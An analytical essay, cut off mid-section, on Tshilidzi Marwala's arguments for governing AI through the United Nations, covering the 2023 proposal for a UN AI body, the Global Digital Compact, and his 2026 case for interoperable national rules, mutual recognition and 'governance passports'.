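# Tshilidzi Marwala's case for governing AI through the United Nations

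## Who Marwala is and what the United Nations can do about AI

Tshilidzi Marwala is a South African researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) and the Rector, or head, of the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research and teaching arm. He argues that AI matters to all of humanity, so countries should coordinate the rules for it and every country should have a voice in them. He thinks the UN is the place to begin.

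That much has stayed the same since 2023, but he now expects a different kind of arrangement. In the United Nations University's *Secretary-General António Guterres Convenes Critical Body to Debate Global Governance*, published in August 2023, Marwala and Amandeep Singh Gill, then the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, supported creating a new UN body for AI. By March 2026, in the university's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Marwala thought a single global regulator was unlikely and wanted countries to make their separate rules work together instead. How much of a retreat this is depends on what the 2023 body could have done. Some international bodies only report on the state of the science, while a few can send inspectors.

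### A researcher in a UN post

Marwala worked on AI long before his UN appointment. He holds a Cambridge doctorate in AI and engineering. According to the podcast page for the United Nations' *Use AI responsibly for a better world*, from July 2026, its subject was neural networks, the programs that learn patterns from examples and now underlie chatbots. The UN's notice of his appointment, *Professor Tshilidzi Marwala of South Africa*, lists work on AI in engineering, finance, social science and medicine. From 2009 he was at the University of Johannesburg, where he rose from dean of engineering to Vice-Chancellor, the head of the university, according to ICEGOV's conference biography, *Tshilidzi Marwala*.

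Some of his concern with who gets a voice comes from that research. In his *ICEGOV Keynote* (2024), a speech to a conference on digital government, Marwala recalled studying why AI language recognition struggles with Ju/'hoansi San, a southern African language with only tens of thousands of speakers and little presence online. This is a good example of who loses when data are scarce, but a weaker argument for international rules, since better data might solve the problem without them.

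Marwala became Rector of the United Nations University (UNU) on 1 March 2023. UNU (2023) announced a five-year term and the rank of Under-Secretary-General. The rank makes him one of the UN's most senior officials but gives him no regulatory power.

The *UNU Charter* (1973), which the UN General Assembly adopted and has twice amended, sets out the powers of the Rector of the United Nations University. UNU exists to do research, train postgraduates and spread knowledge about problems that concern the UN. It is an autonomous organ of the General Assembly, with academic freedom in its choice of subjects and methods. The Rector submits UNU's budget and plan of work to a governing council, directs its research, hires its staff and accepts gifts on its behalf. He can also make agreements with governments, but only about UNU's own activities. None of these powers allows him to make rules for countries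 or companies, or to punish anyone for breaking them.

In an interview with UN Today, Marwala fairly described the university as a bridge between researchers and policymakers. It can give governments evidence and proposals, but they can ignore them. Because the university has academic freedom, his articles are not UN policy. When he writes that a global regulator is unlikely, he is not stating a position that member states have agreed to. His case also calls for some caution because he is a UN official arguing for the UN's importance. That doesn't make the case wrong, but his seniority adds little to it.

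UNU cannot oblige governments to fund it. Apart from tuition fees for its degree programmes, its money comes from voluntary contributions by governments, foundations, universities and individuals, and from the income on those contributions. In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including UNU. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), defines withdrawal from UN entities as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. Two months later, Marwala published his article on why a global regulator is unlikely.

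### Which boards he has sat on

Marwala's other relevant post is a seat on the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. Guterres created the board in August 2023, and the United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General Creates Scientific Advisory Board* names Marwala as a member alongside outside scientists such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Fei-Fei Li. Marwala holds the seat as UNU Rector, because the board's terms of reference (United Nations, 2025) reserve a place for whoever has that job. This role is also advisory. The board tells the Secretary-General and senior UN managers about scientific breakthroughs and helps them draw attention to the ethical and political issues these raise.

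A second appointment is harder to confirm. In the October 2024 keynote, Marwala said he had joined both the Scientific Advisory Board and the "High-Level Advisory Board on AI". The UN had a High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), whose 39 experts began work in October 2023 and delivered their final report in September 2024. Marwala is not among the 39 members listed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023). The South African on the list is Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a professor at the University of Pretoria. He is also absent from a later UN page, *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, which lists two co-chairs and 37 other members. ARUA's short biography, *Prof. Tshilidzi Marwala*, mentions the Scientific Advisory Board but no AI body.

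Other writers use "Board" and "Body" loosely, so the word alone doesn't show which group is meant. For example, IISD, a research institute that follows UN affairs, headlined its article on the new AI body *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance*. The article describes the AI body consulting the Scientific Advisory Board, so the two were separate. A third group with a similar name, the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, dealt with international cooperation in general. Its 2023 report, published through UNU, recommended among other things that governments agree on a timeline for a global system of AI standards.

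The UN's records list Marwala as a member of the Scientific Advisory Board, not the Advisory Body, and they do not explain the wording of the keynote. Neither position would give him authority to regulate. The distinction matters because the Advisory Body's recommendations became an important text in the debate over the UN's role, and on this evidence Marwala did not help write them.

### Who decides, and whether it binds

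Two similar-sounding terms, multilateral and multistakeholder, are important in this debate. In a multilateral process, many states decide together under common rules, as in the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. A multistakeholder process also includes companies, researchers and civil society.

The Advisory Body was multistakeholder, with executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI serving alongside academics and digital-rights campaigners. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, so a minister on it did not speak for a government. Marwala and Gill wanted a multistakeholder body to start the conversation and the UN to be the multilateral setting for the wider debate. The two processes are compatible if one group advises and the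 other decides.

*A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023), a technical note from UNU's own policy research centre, proposes roughly this division. Companies and civil society groups would contribute fully to meetings, but only states would vote, on the grounds that governments, unlike companies, are accountable to their citizens. This is a decent argument against giving companies a vote, but a weaker defence of one vote per state, because many governments are not accountable to their citizens in any serious way, and a country with a million people would have the same vote as one with a billion.

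A treaty binds the states that join it. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues describe one common form, the convention, in which states accept broad principles and obligations and leave specific targets to later agreements (usually called protocols) or to national law. They suggest this form for AI because a convention can stay the same while working groups revise the detailed standards under it as the technology changes.

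Unlike a treaty, a General Assembly resolution is only a recommendation, except on the UN's internal business, such as its budget. States that vote for it make a political commitment but take on no legal duty, and states that vote against it can carry on as before. But resolutions are much quicker to produce than treaties, and every member state takes part in the vote.

States sometimes oppose even texts that commit them to very little. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, gives the example of the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, in late 2023, which did little more than stress the need to understand and address the problem. Five states voted against it, including India and Russia, and eight abstained, including China and Israel. A treaty on the same subject would be harder still to agree on, and it would not bind the states that stayed out, which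 may well be the ones whose weapons worry everyone else.

### Advising, setting standards and inspecting

Marwala and Gill named three existing institutions as possible models for a UN body on AI: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These institutions do very different jobs and require very different things from governments.

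The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC, in which thousands of scientists review the published research on climate change and report what it shows. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues put the interval between its major assessments at five to seven years, which they consider far too slow for AI. They suggest reporting yearly or more often. The IPCC makes no rules; governments negotiate those elsewhere, using its findings. States give up almost no sovereignty by joining such a body, but the United States still put the IPCC on the same withdrawal list as UNU. ICAO and the IAEA were not on that list.

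The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets technical standards for civil aviation, such as requirements for pilots' licences and the airworthiness of aircraft. Its member states agree on these standards under a treaty. An assembly of all the members elects a smaller council (36 states in 2023), which approves proposals from technical commissions. Each government writes the standards into its own law and enforces them at home; ICAO does not police airlines. A government that departs from a standard is supposed to notify ICAO. States follow the standards largely out of self-interest. They recognise one another's licences and certificates only if these meet the common minimum, so a country that falls below it risks having its aircraft turned away abroad.

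The IAEA sets standards for nuclear safety and also inspects nuclear sites. States sign agreements with the agency and declare what nuclear material they hold, and inspectors visit the sites to check the declarations. If the figures don't match, the agency's 35-member board can report the state to the UN Security Council. This is about as intrusive as international oversight gets in peacetime, but it still depends on the state's consent. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors at the end of 2002, and the agency could not force its way back in.

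Nabil thinks the nuclear inspection model fits AI badly. Nuclear programmes need reactors and fissile material, which are physical and hard to obtain, and much of the expertise is secret. AI depends more on data, algorithms and skills that are far easier to obtain, and private companies do much of the work. Governments also broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, but they have no comparable agreement about the long-term risks of AI.

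These objections are not equally strong. Nabil concedes that advanced systems need a lot of physical computing equipment, and a large data centre is hard to hide, so inspectors would at least have sites to visit for the most powerful models. The lack of agreement about risk is a more serious problem. A nuclear inspector compares a quantity of uranium with a declared figure, but states would have to agree on what counts as a violation before an inspector could look for one at an AI company.

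Marwala and Gill gave the new body two possible tasks, gathering expertise for member states and supporting joint research on AI for sustainable development. Neither task requires inspecting data centres, so it is not clear that they had inspectors in mind, even though the mention of the IAEA suggests it.

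## 2023–2024: from a proposed UN body to the Global Digital Compact

Marwala and Gill's August 2023 article first appeared in Daily Maverick, a South African newspaper, and the United Nations University then republished it. They argue for starting at the UN because AI's effects cross borders, a few companies and countries hold most of the data and power, and countries with no say still bear some of the harms.

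### The argument of August 2023

Marwala and Gill argue that AI's effects cross borders. They say that AI used in finance or war in one place could do damage around the world, and that surveillance technology from advanced countries has been marketed in the Global South (lower- and middle-income countries, mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America) at the expense of freedom there. They also note that 2.7 billion people had no internet connection, and worry that AI will be concentrated in a small number of companies that build the powerful applications while everyone else supplies data and pays for the results.

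Marwala and Gill's best example of the harm is medical. Poorer countries have too few specialist doctors, so they have a lot to gain from software that diagnoses disease. But developers train this software mainly on data from the Global North, so it may be less accurate for patients elsewhere. The people who need it most could get the worst diagnoses, and some could die as a result. Marwala and Gill don't think synthetic data (computer-generated records made to resemble real ones) can solve this, because its quality depends on real data, which is just as unevenly spread.

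Marwala was a little more hopeful about synthetic data that October, in a lecture at UNU-MERIT, one of the university's institutes. He said it could ease the data shortage in the Global South but was less reliable than real data, according to Tammik's *Insights from UNU Rector Tshilidzi Marwala on the governance of AI* (2023). He also wanted data on climate and sustainable development to move freely across borders so that scientists could build more accurate models.

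Marwala and Gill conclude from this that because AI matters to all humanity, governing it should be a matter for all humanity. That doesn't follow without more argument. American interest rates affect borrowers in nearly every country, but hardly anyone thinks the General Assembly should set them. A country affected by a technology has reason to want a say in governing it, but that doesn't settle how much say it should have, or whether one set of rules would work better than many.

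The examples also support different remedies. To fix the medical tools, a country needs records from its own patients, money to collect them and a health regulator that can test the software before hospitals buy it. Foreign help would be useful, but none of this requires a global rule. National rules are much less useful against a financial crash or a battlefield accident that starts abroad. Preventing these depends on restraint by the few states that have the most powerful systems, and a vote of 193 countries can't guarantee that. So the medical example best shows why poorer countries deserve a voice, but it is not a particularly good argument for global regulation.

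Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made a related objection to a leaked draft of the Advisory Body's report. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, Kerry (2024) wrote, "Global cooperation is not the same as global governance." He thinks smaller groups of like-minded countries, such as the G7 group of rich democracies, can act faster than 193 states with very different interests. He thinks the UN should concentrate on spreading access to AI and the skills to use it.

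The best reply comes from Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, he argues that the UN is the only platform on which every country can take part. Many of these developing countries have found international tax and debt arrangements unfair and very hard to correct, so they want to be involved in AI rules early, before they depend on technology and rules that others made. This fills some of the gap in Marwala and Gill's reasoning by giving a reason to start at the UN even if smaller groups are quicker.

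There was certainly a gap in representation. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. Kerry replies that the countries where AI is most advanced naturally took the lead, and that the count leaves out other ways of taking part. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, for example, have all joined some international efforts. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't show why other countries should accept what the rich ones decide.

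Marwala and Gill's more modest argument in 2023, that the debate should happen at the UN, holds up well. Even some critics of a global regulator accept it. In *Should the UN govern global AI?*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) rejected a single governing body for the foreseeable future, but called the UN's role essential because it can bring together more countries than any rival forum.

### The trouble with the nuclear model

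Marwala and Gill reported that the Secretary-General had welcomed calls for a new UN entity. Their source was Guterres's speech to the Security Council on 18 July, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023), and their description of the entity follows his closely. But they left out that he also wanted it to help "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", so the nuclear comparison fits his speech better than their article.

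Chatham House, a London think tank, had already published a critique of that comparison in June. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) starts from the physical contrast that Nabil also draws. It adds that nuclear materials leave measurable traces, so inspectors can expose secret work from tiny samples, and that open-source releases make AI even harder to contain. Guterres conceded part of this in his speech when he told the Council that AI tools can move around the world and leave very little trace.

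Afina and Lewis also argue that the danger of nuclear weapons was plain after Hiroshima, whereas in mid-2023 there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. This is a reason not to hurry, but it does not affect whether inspections would work if the evidence became stronger. Afina and Lewis would prefer an agency modelled on the IPCC, or a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its technical standards and regulations.

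The best answer to the physical objection is to inspect computer chips instead of software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens advanced chips to nuclear material: both are expensive, have civilian and military uses, can be counted, and come from a small number of suppliers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes checking the chips in a data centre by their unique identifiers and rates this as highly feasible within a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes limiting inspections to the largest clusters and designing them to protect trade secrets.

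Afina and Lewis, like Nabil, accept that training AI can take a lot of computing equipment, so the two sides are closer than they look. The objection is strong against attempts to control finished models, which people can copy, but much weaker against attempts to monitor the training of the largest ones.

But chip inspectors would lack some advantages that nuclear inspectors have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concedes that chips are not radioactive, so border detectors can't pick up smuggled ones. Even an inspector who accounts for every chip doesn't know what the chips have been computing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA for AI" could copy the agency's form without its means of knowing what states are doing. Chip counts might support a limit on how much computing power anyone uses, but they would be a poor way to check whether a model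 is safe.

Another part of the nuclear arrangement suits Marwala's concerns better. States that accept the IAEA's safeguards get help with the peaceful use of nuclear technology, and poorer countries could gain from a similar bargain over AI. But an AI agency would need something to offer, and private companies own most of what these countries would want.

By March 2024 the search for a single institution had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), and many people expected several overlapping ones instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several proposals that combine functions from the IAEA, the IPCC, ICAO and the physics laboratory CERN.

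### What Marwala asked for in 2024

Marwala's demands became more specific as the UN prepared for the Summit of the Future, its September 2024 meeting on international cooperation. Governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology and AI, to adopt at the summit. In August he welcomed the draft in an article for The Japan Times, which the United Nations University republished as *The UN Is Charting a New Course for Our Technology Future*. He wanted the Compact to close gaps in access and data, and to encourage partnerships between rich and poor countries.

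He connected these gaps to the emigration of skilled workers, or "brain drain". If the good AI jobs are in a few countries, such as the United States, researchers from elsewhere will move there and work on problems that have little to do with their own countries' needs. Concentration could therefore keep making itself worse, which is a better argument for spreading research than the usual appeal to fairness. He also raised the environmental harm, including the large amounts of water that servers consume.

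On 19 September, three days before states adopted the Compact, Marwala spoke in New York at an event that UNU ran with the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute. He called for robust, globally accepted ways to measure AI risks and repeated his request that data relevant to sustainable development should flow across borders, with attention to safety. He also wanted the UN's efforts to fit with regional ones, naming the African Union's new digital compact and the EU's AI Act.

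His demand about data is in tension with the worry he and Gill had expressed the year before. If poorer countries let their data out but have no computing power of their own, the profits may go to foreign companies, while these countries supply the data and pay for the products. Marwala limited the demand to data useful for development, which helps, but health and farming records are commercially valuable too. Letting data cross borders would work better if these countries also had local computing power and some control over who uses the data and for what.

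Harmonising the rules is harder than his list suggests, because the EU's AI Act is law, the African compact is a regional strategy, and the Advisory Body could only give advice. Still, a year after he and Gill had asked for a universal approach, he was asking how separate regional approaches could fit together.

Marwala thought the big challenge would be implementing the Compact. Anna Karin Eneström, the Swedish ambassador who helped lead the negotiations on it, agreed at the same event. They had good reason to worry, since the Compact would not be legally binding on states.

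In the same remarks, Marwala confused two bodies. He said the International Scientific Panel on AI had finally released its report, but the panel did not exist yet. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) confirms that the report released that day was the Advisory Body's. That report recommended creating a panel. States settled how the panel would work only in August 2025, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Marwala also referred to good things that member states had endorsed. If he meant the report's recommendations, governments had not endorsed them.

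### The figure of 134 development targets

In his keynote on 2 October, after states had adopted the Compact, Marwala welcomed it as a guiding framework. He also described how AI could help with the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 goals for 2030, and said it could contribute to 134 targets across 79% of the goals.

The number comes from *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020), but Marwala got the percentage slightly wrong. The 134 targets are 79% of the 169 targets under the 17 goals, not 79% of the goals, and they are spread across all 17.

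He also left out Vinuesa and colleagues' finding that AI might hinder 59 targets, or 35%. The two figures add up to 193, but there are only 169 targets, so at least 24 must be on both lists. Ending extreme poverty is one of them. AI can help direct aid by finding poor areas in satellite images, but it may also widen inequality by raising the qualifications that employers demand.

Both numbers count targets and don't measure how much AI will help or harm. A target counts towards the 134 if AI might help with it at all. The researchers looked for published evidence that AI could affect each target and reached a consensus on what they found. When they took account of how well the evidence fitted each target, the share that AI might help fell from 79% to 71%, and the share it might hinder fell from 35% to 23%. They suggest that a bias in AI research towards positive effects may explain part of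 the larger fall. Many of the favourable studies also took place in laboratories, or used prototypes and small datasets, so their results may not carry over to settings such as village clinics.

A newer review, *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact* by Palliyil, Cai and colleagues (2026), is less encouraging about the poorest countries, although it covers only tools that individuals choose to use, such as health apps and voice assistants. They reviewed 131 studies and scored the effects from −3 to +3. The average was 1.02, which they describe as slightly positive. None of the uses was directly connected to the goals on poverty, gender equality, clean water, energy or life on land. The studies had no information about impact for nearly two-thirds of the uses, so the average is based on a minority of them.

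The original study supports Marwala's case better than the number he took from it does, because there would be much less need to govern AI if it helped with 134 targets and did no harm.

### What the Advisory Body recommended

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI made seven recommendations:

1. An independent scientific panel would report every year on what AI can do, its risks and where researchers disagree or lack evidence.
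2. Governments and other participants would meet twice a year for a policy dialogue on AI governance.
3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems.
4. A network of training centres would offer expertise, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs.
5. A global fund would help countries that can't otherwise afford these things.
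6. A global data framework would set common principles for AI training data and ways of sharing them.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six.

Several of these match what Marwala wanted. The standards exchange could help produce accepted ways of measuring risk, and the training network and the fund address the gap between rich and poor countries. The data framework could also ease the tension in his position on data by encouraging data trusts, in which trustees control access on terms set by the data's owners. But the Advisory Body warned that the fund could not guarantee access to computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get.

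It did not recommend an international agency, although its terms of reference had asked it to consider one. It thought nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, and it saw little appetite among governments for an expensive new organisation. It had also chosen to focus on what the UN could achieve within a year. The decision was partly political, so it doesn't show that an agency would be a bad idea.

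The Advisory Body left room to change course if the risks became more serious. Possible triggers included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". The plan's weakness is the time needed to act on it. The Advisory Body admitted that a response might come too late if states waited for a threat to emerge, and it relied on the scientific panel and the dialogue to give enough warning. But a warning would help only if states could then set up an agency quickly, and Kerry and colleagues point out that bodies like the IAEA took decades to build.

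### What states agreed to

States adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, the summit's main agreement. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, lists the compact's five objectives: closing digital divides, widening the benefits of the digital economy, keeping online spaces safe and respectful of human rights, improving how countries govern data, and strengthening the international governance of AI. On AI, states mainly committed to creating a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue, which the UN set up later.

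Members of the Advisory Body wrote in the Taipei Times (2024) that states had taken up several of their recommendations. The claim is plausible, because the Advisory Body had published an interim report in December 2023 and consulted governments throughout. The final report can't have had much influence by itself, since it came out three days before states adopted the Compact, which they had negotiated for 18 months.

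The Compact was weaker on funding. Alison Gillwald, who runs the research group Research ICT Africa, told TechCentral that negotiators had removed a solidarity fund for infrastructure and another for digital inequality but kept the idea of one for AI. She thought this would widen the gap between people who are barely connected and those already able to take part in the digital economy. This objection is serious on Marwala's own terms, because a village without a reliable connection can't do much with an AI fund. Gillwald still regarded the agreement as something to build on.

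| What Marwala wanted | What the Compact contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A voice for every country | A Global Dialogue, with no power to make rules | Met |
| Shared expertise for governments | A Scientific Panel, with the details left for later | Met in principle |
| A new UN entity for AI | The Panel and the Dialogue, but no agency | Weakened |
| Smaller gaps in access and data | A shared objective, without the two solidarity funds | Weakened |
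| Development data that can cross borders | An objective on data governance, with no legal duty to share | Weakened |
| Attention to environmental costs | A final text without some of the passages on climate, according to Gillwald | Partly left out |
| Accepted methods of measuring risk | No agreed method | Left for later |
| UN, African and EU rules that fit together | No binding way to align them | Left for later |

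The demands that were most fully met were those that required the least of governments. A state can join a discussion or read a scientific report without spending much or changing its laws. Aligning its rules with those of other countries may require it to give up some control over its own, and the Compact did not legally oblige any state to do that.

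## 2026: making national rules work together instead of creating one regulator

By mid-2026 more than 80 countries had advanced AI strategies or legislation, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026). In his March 2026 article for the United Nations University, Marwala accepts that this variety will last. "A single global AI regulator is unlikely to form," he writes, because AI matters too much geopolitically for governments to give up control of it. But he thinks regulatory interoperability is feasible, meaning arrangements that let different countries' rules work together without becoming identical.

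The reason is sound, but it also counts against his alternative. A government that accepts another country's safety certificates also gives up some control, though less, and it can stop accepting them later.

### Three layers and the gaps between them

Marwala divides AI governance into three layers. At the international level, the UN, the G20 group of major economies and the G77 group of developing countries agree on principles, which are rarely enforceable. National governments make law, but their approaches differ. The EU has a comprehensive AI Act, the United States prefers flexibility, and China treats AI as part of its wider system of state oversight. Technical standards and company safety protocols form the third layer, which changes fastest. Marwala thinks an update on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can affect AI development sooner than a treaty that took years to negotiate.

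Marwala worries that developers will practise regulatory arbitrage by moving to wherever the rules are weakest. He compares them to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles down the coast. If avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage, countries may weaken their rules to attract companies, leading to a race to the bottom. He also thinks that having different rules in each country favours the largest companies, because small ones can't afford lawyers for dozens of legal systems.

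These two complaints don't fit together very well. A company needs all those lawyers because the rules apply in every country where it sells, so it couldn't escape strict rules by moving.

### Do AI developers move to escape the rules?

The merchants' trick avoids a tax on landing goods, but they would still owe a tax charged at the market where they sell them. Much AI regulation works like the market tax. Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the law to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based, so a developer that moves from Paris to Dubai is still covered if it sells in Paris.

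*AI regulation*, an article by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold on how companies and governments respond to each other's moves, concludes that this sort of evasion is relatively rare, even among companies with digital products. One reason is that companies know governments can extend their rules to conduct abroad. In 2018, for example, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, the US Congress passed a law that covers American companies' data wherever they keep it.

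Lancieri and colleagues also give an example of successful arbitrage. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law has a generous "fair use" defence, and then offered the service to Europeans, even though the scanning might have been illegal in the EU. AI developers may have the same opportunity, since it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training a model outside the EU.

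The evidence on relocation doesn't fit well with Marwala's theory, which predicts that development will leave while sales continue. *New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 3.3% to 4.3% of European startups with venture capital relocate, and that 97% of those keep some operations at home. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) draws on interviews with the founders and executives of 71 companies, most of which had moved their headquarters to the United States. Markets and funding were their main reasons, although many also wanted more flexible regulation. All of them had kept their technical and research work in the EU.

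Neither study settles the matter. Both cover several kinds of technology company, and the bank's sample was not representative. The companies in that sample moved between 2010 and 2024, so few of them can have moved to escape the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024.

Some evidence favours Marwala. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports a survey in which 24% of founders said they had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it. The figure would be more useful if it separated the two groups. A Norwegian technology association told Computer Weekly that startups were looking to the UK, where the AI Act doesn't burden them, but it also mentioned better access to capital. A startup that moves to London will still have to follow the Act if it wants customers in the EU.

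Large developers more often respond to strict rules by holding products back. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the data end. These delays are a drawback of strict rules, but they are not arbitrage, because the country with the strict rules goes without the product instead of receiving an unsafe one.

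Marwala's worry is more convincing in cases that market rules don't reach. A rule that applies at the point of sale comes too late if a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, and the AI Act exempts systems built only for scientific research. Such a rule also doesn't protect people outside the market. If criminals use a model sold in one country to attack a hospital in another, a ban in the hospital's own country wouldn't protect it.

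Companies can also weaken rules without relocating. Lancieri and colleagues describe how technology companies used the race for innovation to press California's governor to veto an AI safety bill in 2024. A threat to leave, or to withhold a product, may be enough. This pressure is a more plausible cause of a race to the bottom than laboratories moving abroad, and small countries are the most exposed to it. The EU can set terms because companies want its customers, but a small African country that demanded its own safety tests might not get the product.

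### Recognising each other's safety checks

Marwala first proposes mutual recognition, meaning that if a system meets a trusted safety standard in one country, others should accept the result. Governments would use the UN and the G20 to agree on which risks are unacceptable. They would also align national law with technical standards, especially those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so that a country with few regulators could have credible rules without writing them from scratch. Finally, to sell a model, developers would have to keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained, tested, evaluated and monitored it.

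The plan would help with the problem of small markets, because under a shared standard a company would have to pass one set of tests instead of dozens. But countries that adopt ISO's standards also adopt the priorities of whoever wrote them. Marwala sees this danger and wants standards bodies to be more representative. However, a government with few regulators probably has few engineers to send to ISO meetings, so inviting it to take part won't be enough to get it represented.

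Others had reached similar conclusions. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed a UN mechanism to make national AI rules interoperable while preserving national sovereignty. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) takes up Costa Rica's suggestion of a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which would include shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports, and tests in several languages.

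Chatham House regards these measures as technical and not overtly political. That seems right for incident reports but doubtful for risk categories. The EU bans some systems that score people on their social behaviour, for example, and a government that wants such a system is unlikely to classify it as an unacceptable risk. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmented rules with occasional cooperation, probably within blocs of countries that share interests. Such blocs could agree on more, but countries outside them would be no better off than before.

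Marwala's two precedents are shipping containers and the Basel Accords, a set of international agreements on bank regulation. Containers made trade cheaper because ports everywhere could handle boxes of the same dimensions. Countries didn't have to agree on what was inside, and customs officers could still open them. A standard format for AI documents would work similarly, and it is probably the easiest part of his plan.

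A closer parallel is the 1972 International Convention for Safe Containers, which came out of a conference that the UN helped to convene. Under the convention, a container approved by one member state carries a safety plate that the others accept. This mutual recognition has worked for decades. But a container that passes a strength test in one country is just as strong in another, whereas an AI model may refuse a dangerous request in English and grant it in Swahili, and its developer may change it a month after it is tested.

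The Basel Accords are a better guide to the difficulties. They set minimum levels of capital that banks should hold against losses, but they aren't legally binding, and each country writes them into its own law. Marwala says only that they partly aligned financial regulation, which is fair. The second accord, from 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate some of their risks, and the 2008 financial crisis showed how badly banks had underestimated those risks. A small group of central banks and supervisors, mostly from rich countries, wrote the early accords, so the precedent supports international coordination, but not particularly through the UN.

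### Who would check a governance passport?

Unlike an ordinary passport, which a state issues and the traveller can't write, a governance passport would begin as the developer's account of its own product, so its value depends on who checks it. Marwala says multilateral institutions can help develop the metrics and methods of verification, but he doesn't say who would do the checking or pay for it.

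Marwala also worked on the problem in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief he wrote with Bengio, Gill and university researchers. The brief covers possible ways to check claims about the most capable models without exposing secrets, including audits by people, safeguards in software and hardware, and checks on the use of computing power. Like chip counts, checks on computing power reveal little about a model's safety.

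Independent checking is still weak. In July 2026, Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* reported the UN Scientific Panel's finding that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. Government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. An auditor could confirm that every entry in a passport was true and still miss a danger if the developer never ran the test that would have revealed it.

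None of the possible checkers is ideal. The developer's home government has the easiest access, but it may want its own companies to succeed, and China and the United States are unlikely to trust each other's certificates. Private auditors would depend on fees from the companies they audit. If every importing country repeated the tests, mutual recognition would save very little. An international laboratory might be the most widely trusted, but it would need access to models and the authority to demand it. That would bring back some of the central institution that Marwala thinks is unlikely.

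The most practical compromise is probably a network of national testing bodies that can repeat one another's tests and publish disagreements. Countries would accept one another's certificates by default but could suspend a certificate if a second laboratory got a different result. Poorer countries would need a share in running the network, because otherwise they would be accepting certificates they had no way to question.

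Even a trusted passport would not guarantee access, because the developer's government can still forbid the export after the importing country has recognised the certificate. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the restricted version of its Mythos model.

### Cutting the cake

*Cutting the Cake of AI Governance*, which the United Nations University published ten days after the arbitrage article, addresses the problem of secrecy. Developers know much more about their models than regulators do, and Marwala wants rules that give them a reason to share that knowledge. His solution borrows from the cutter–chooser rule, in which one person cuts a cake in two and the other picks a piece. The cutter expects to be left with the smaller piece, so cutting evenly is safest.

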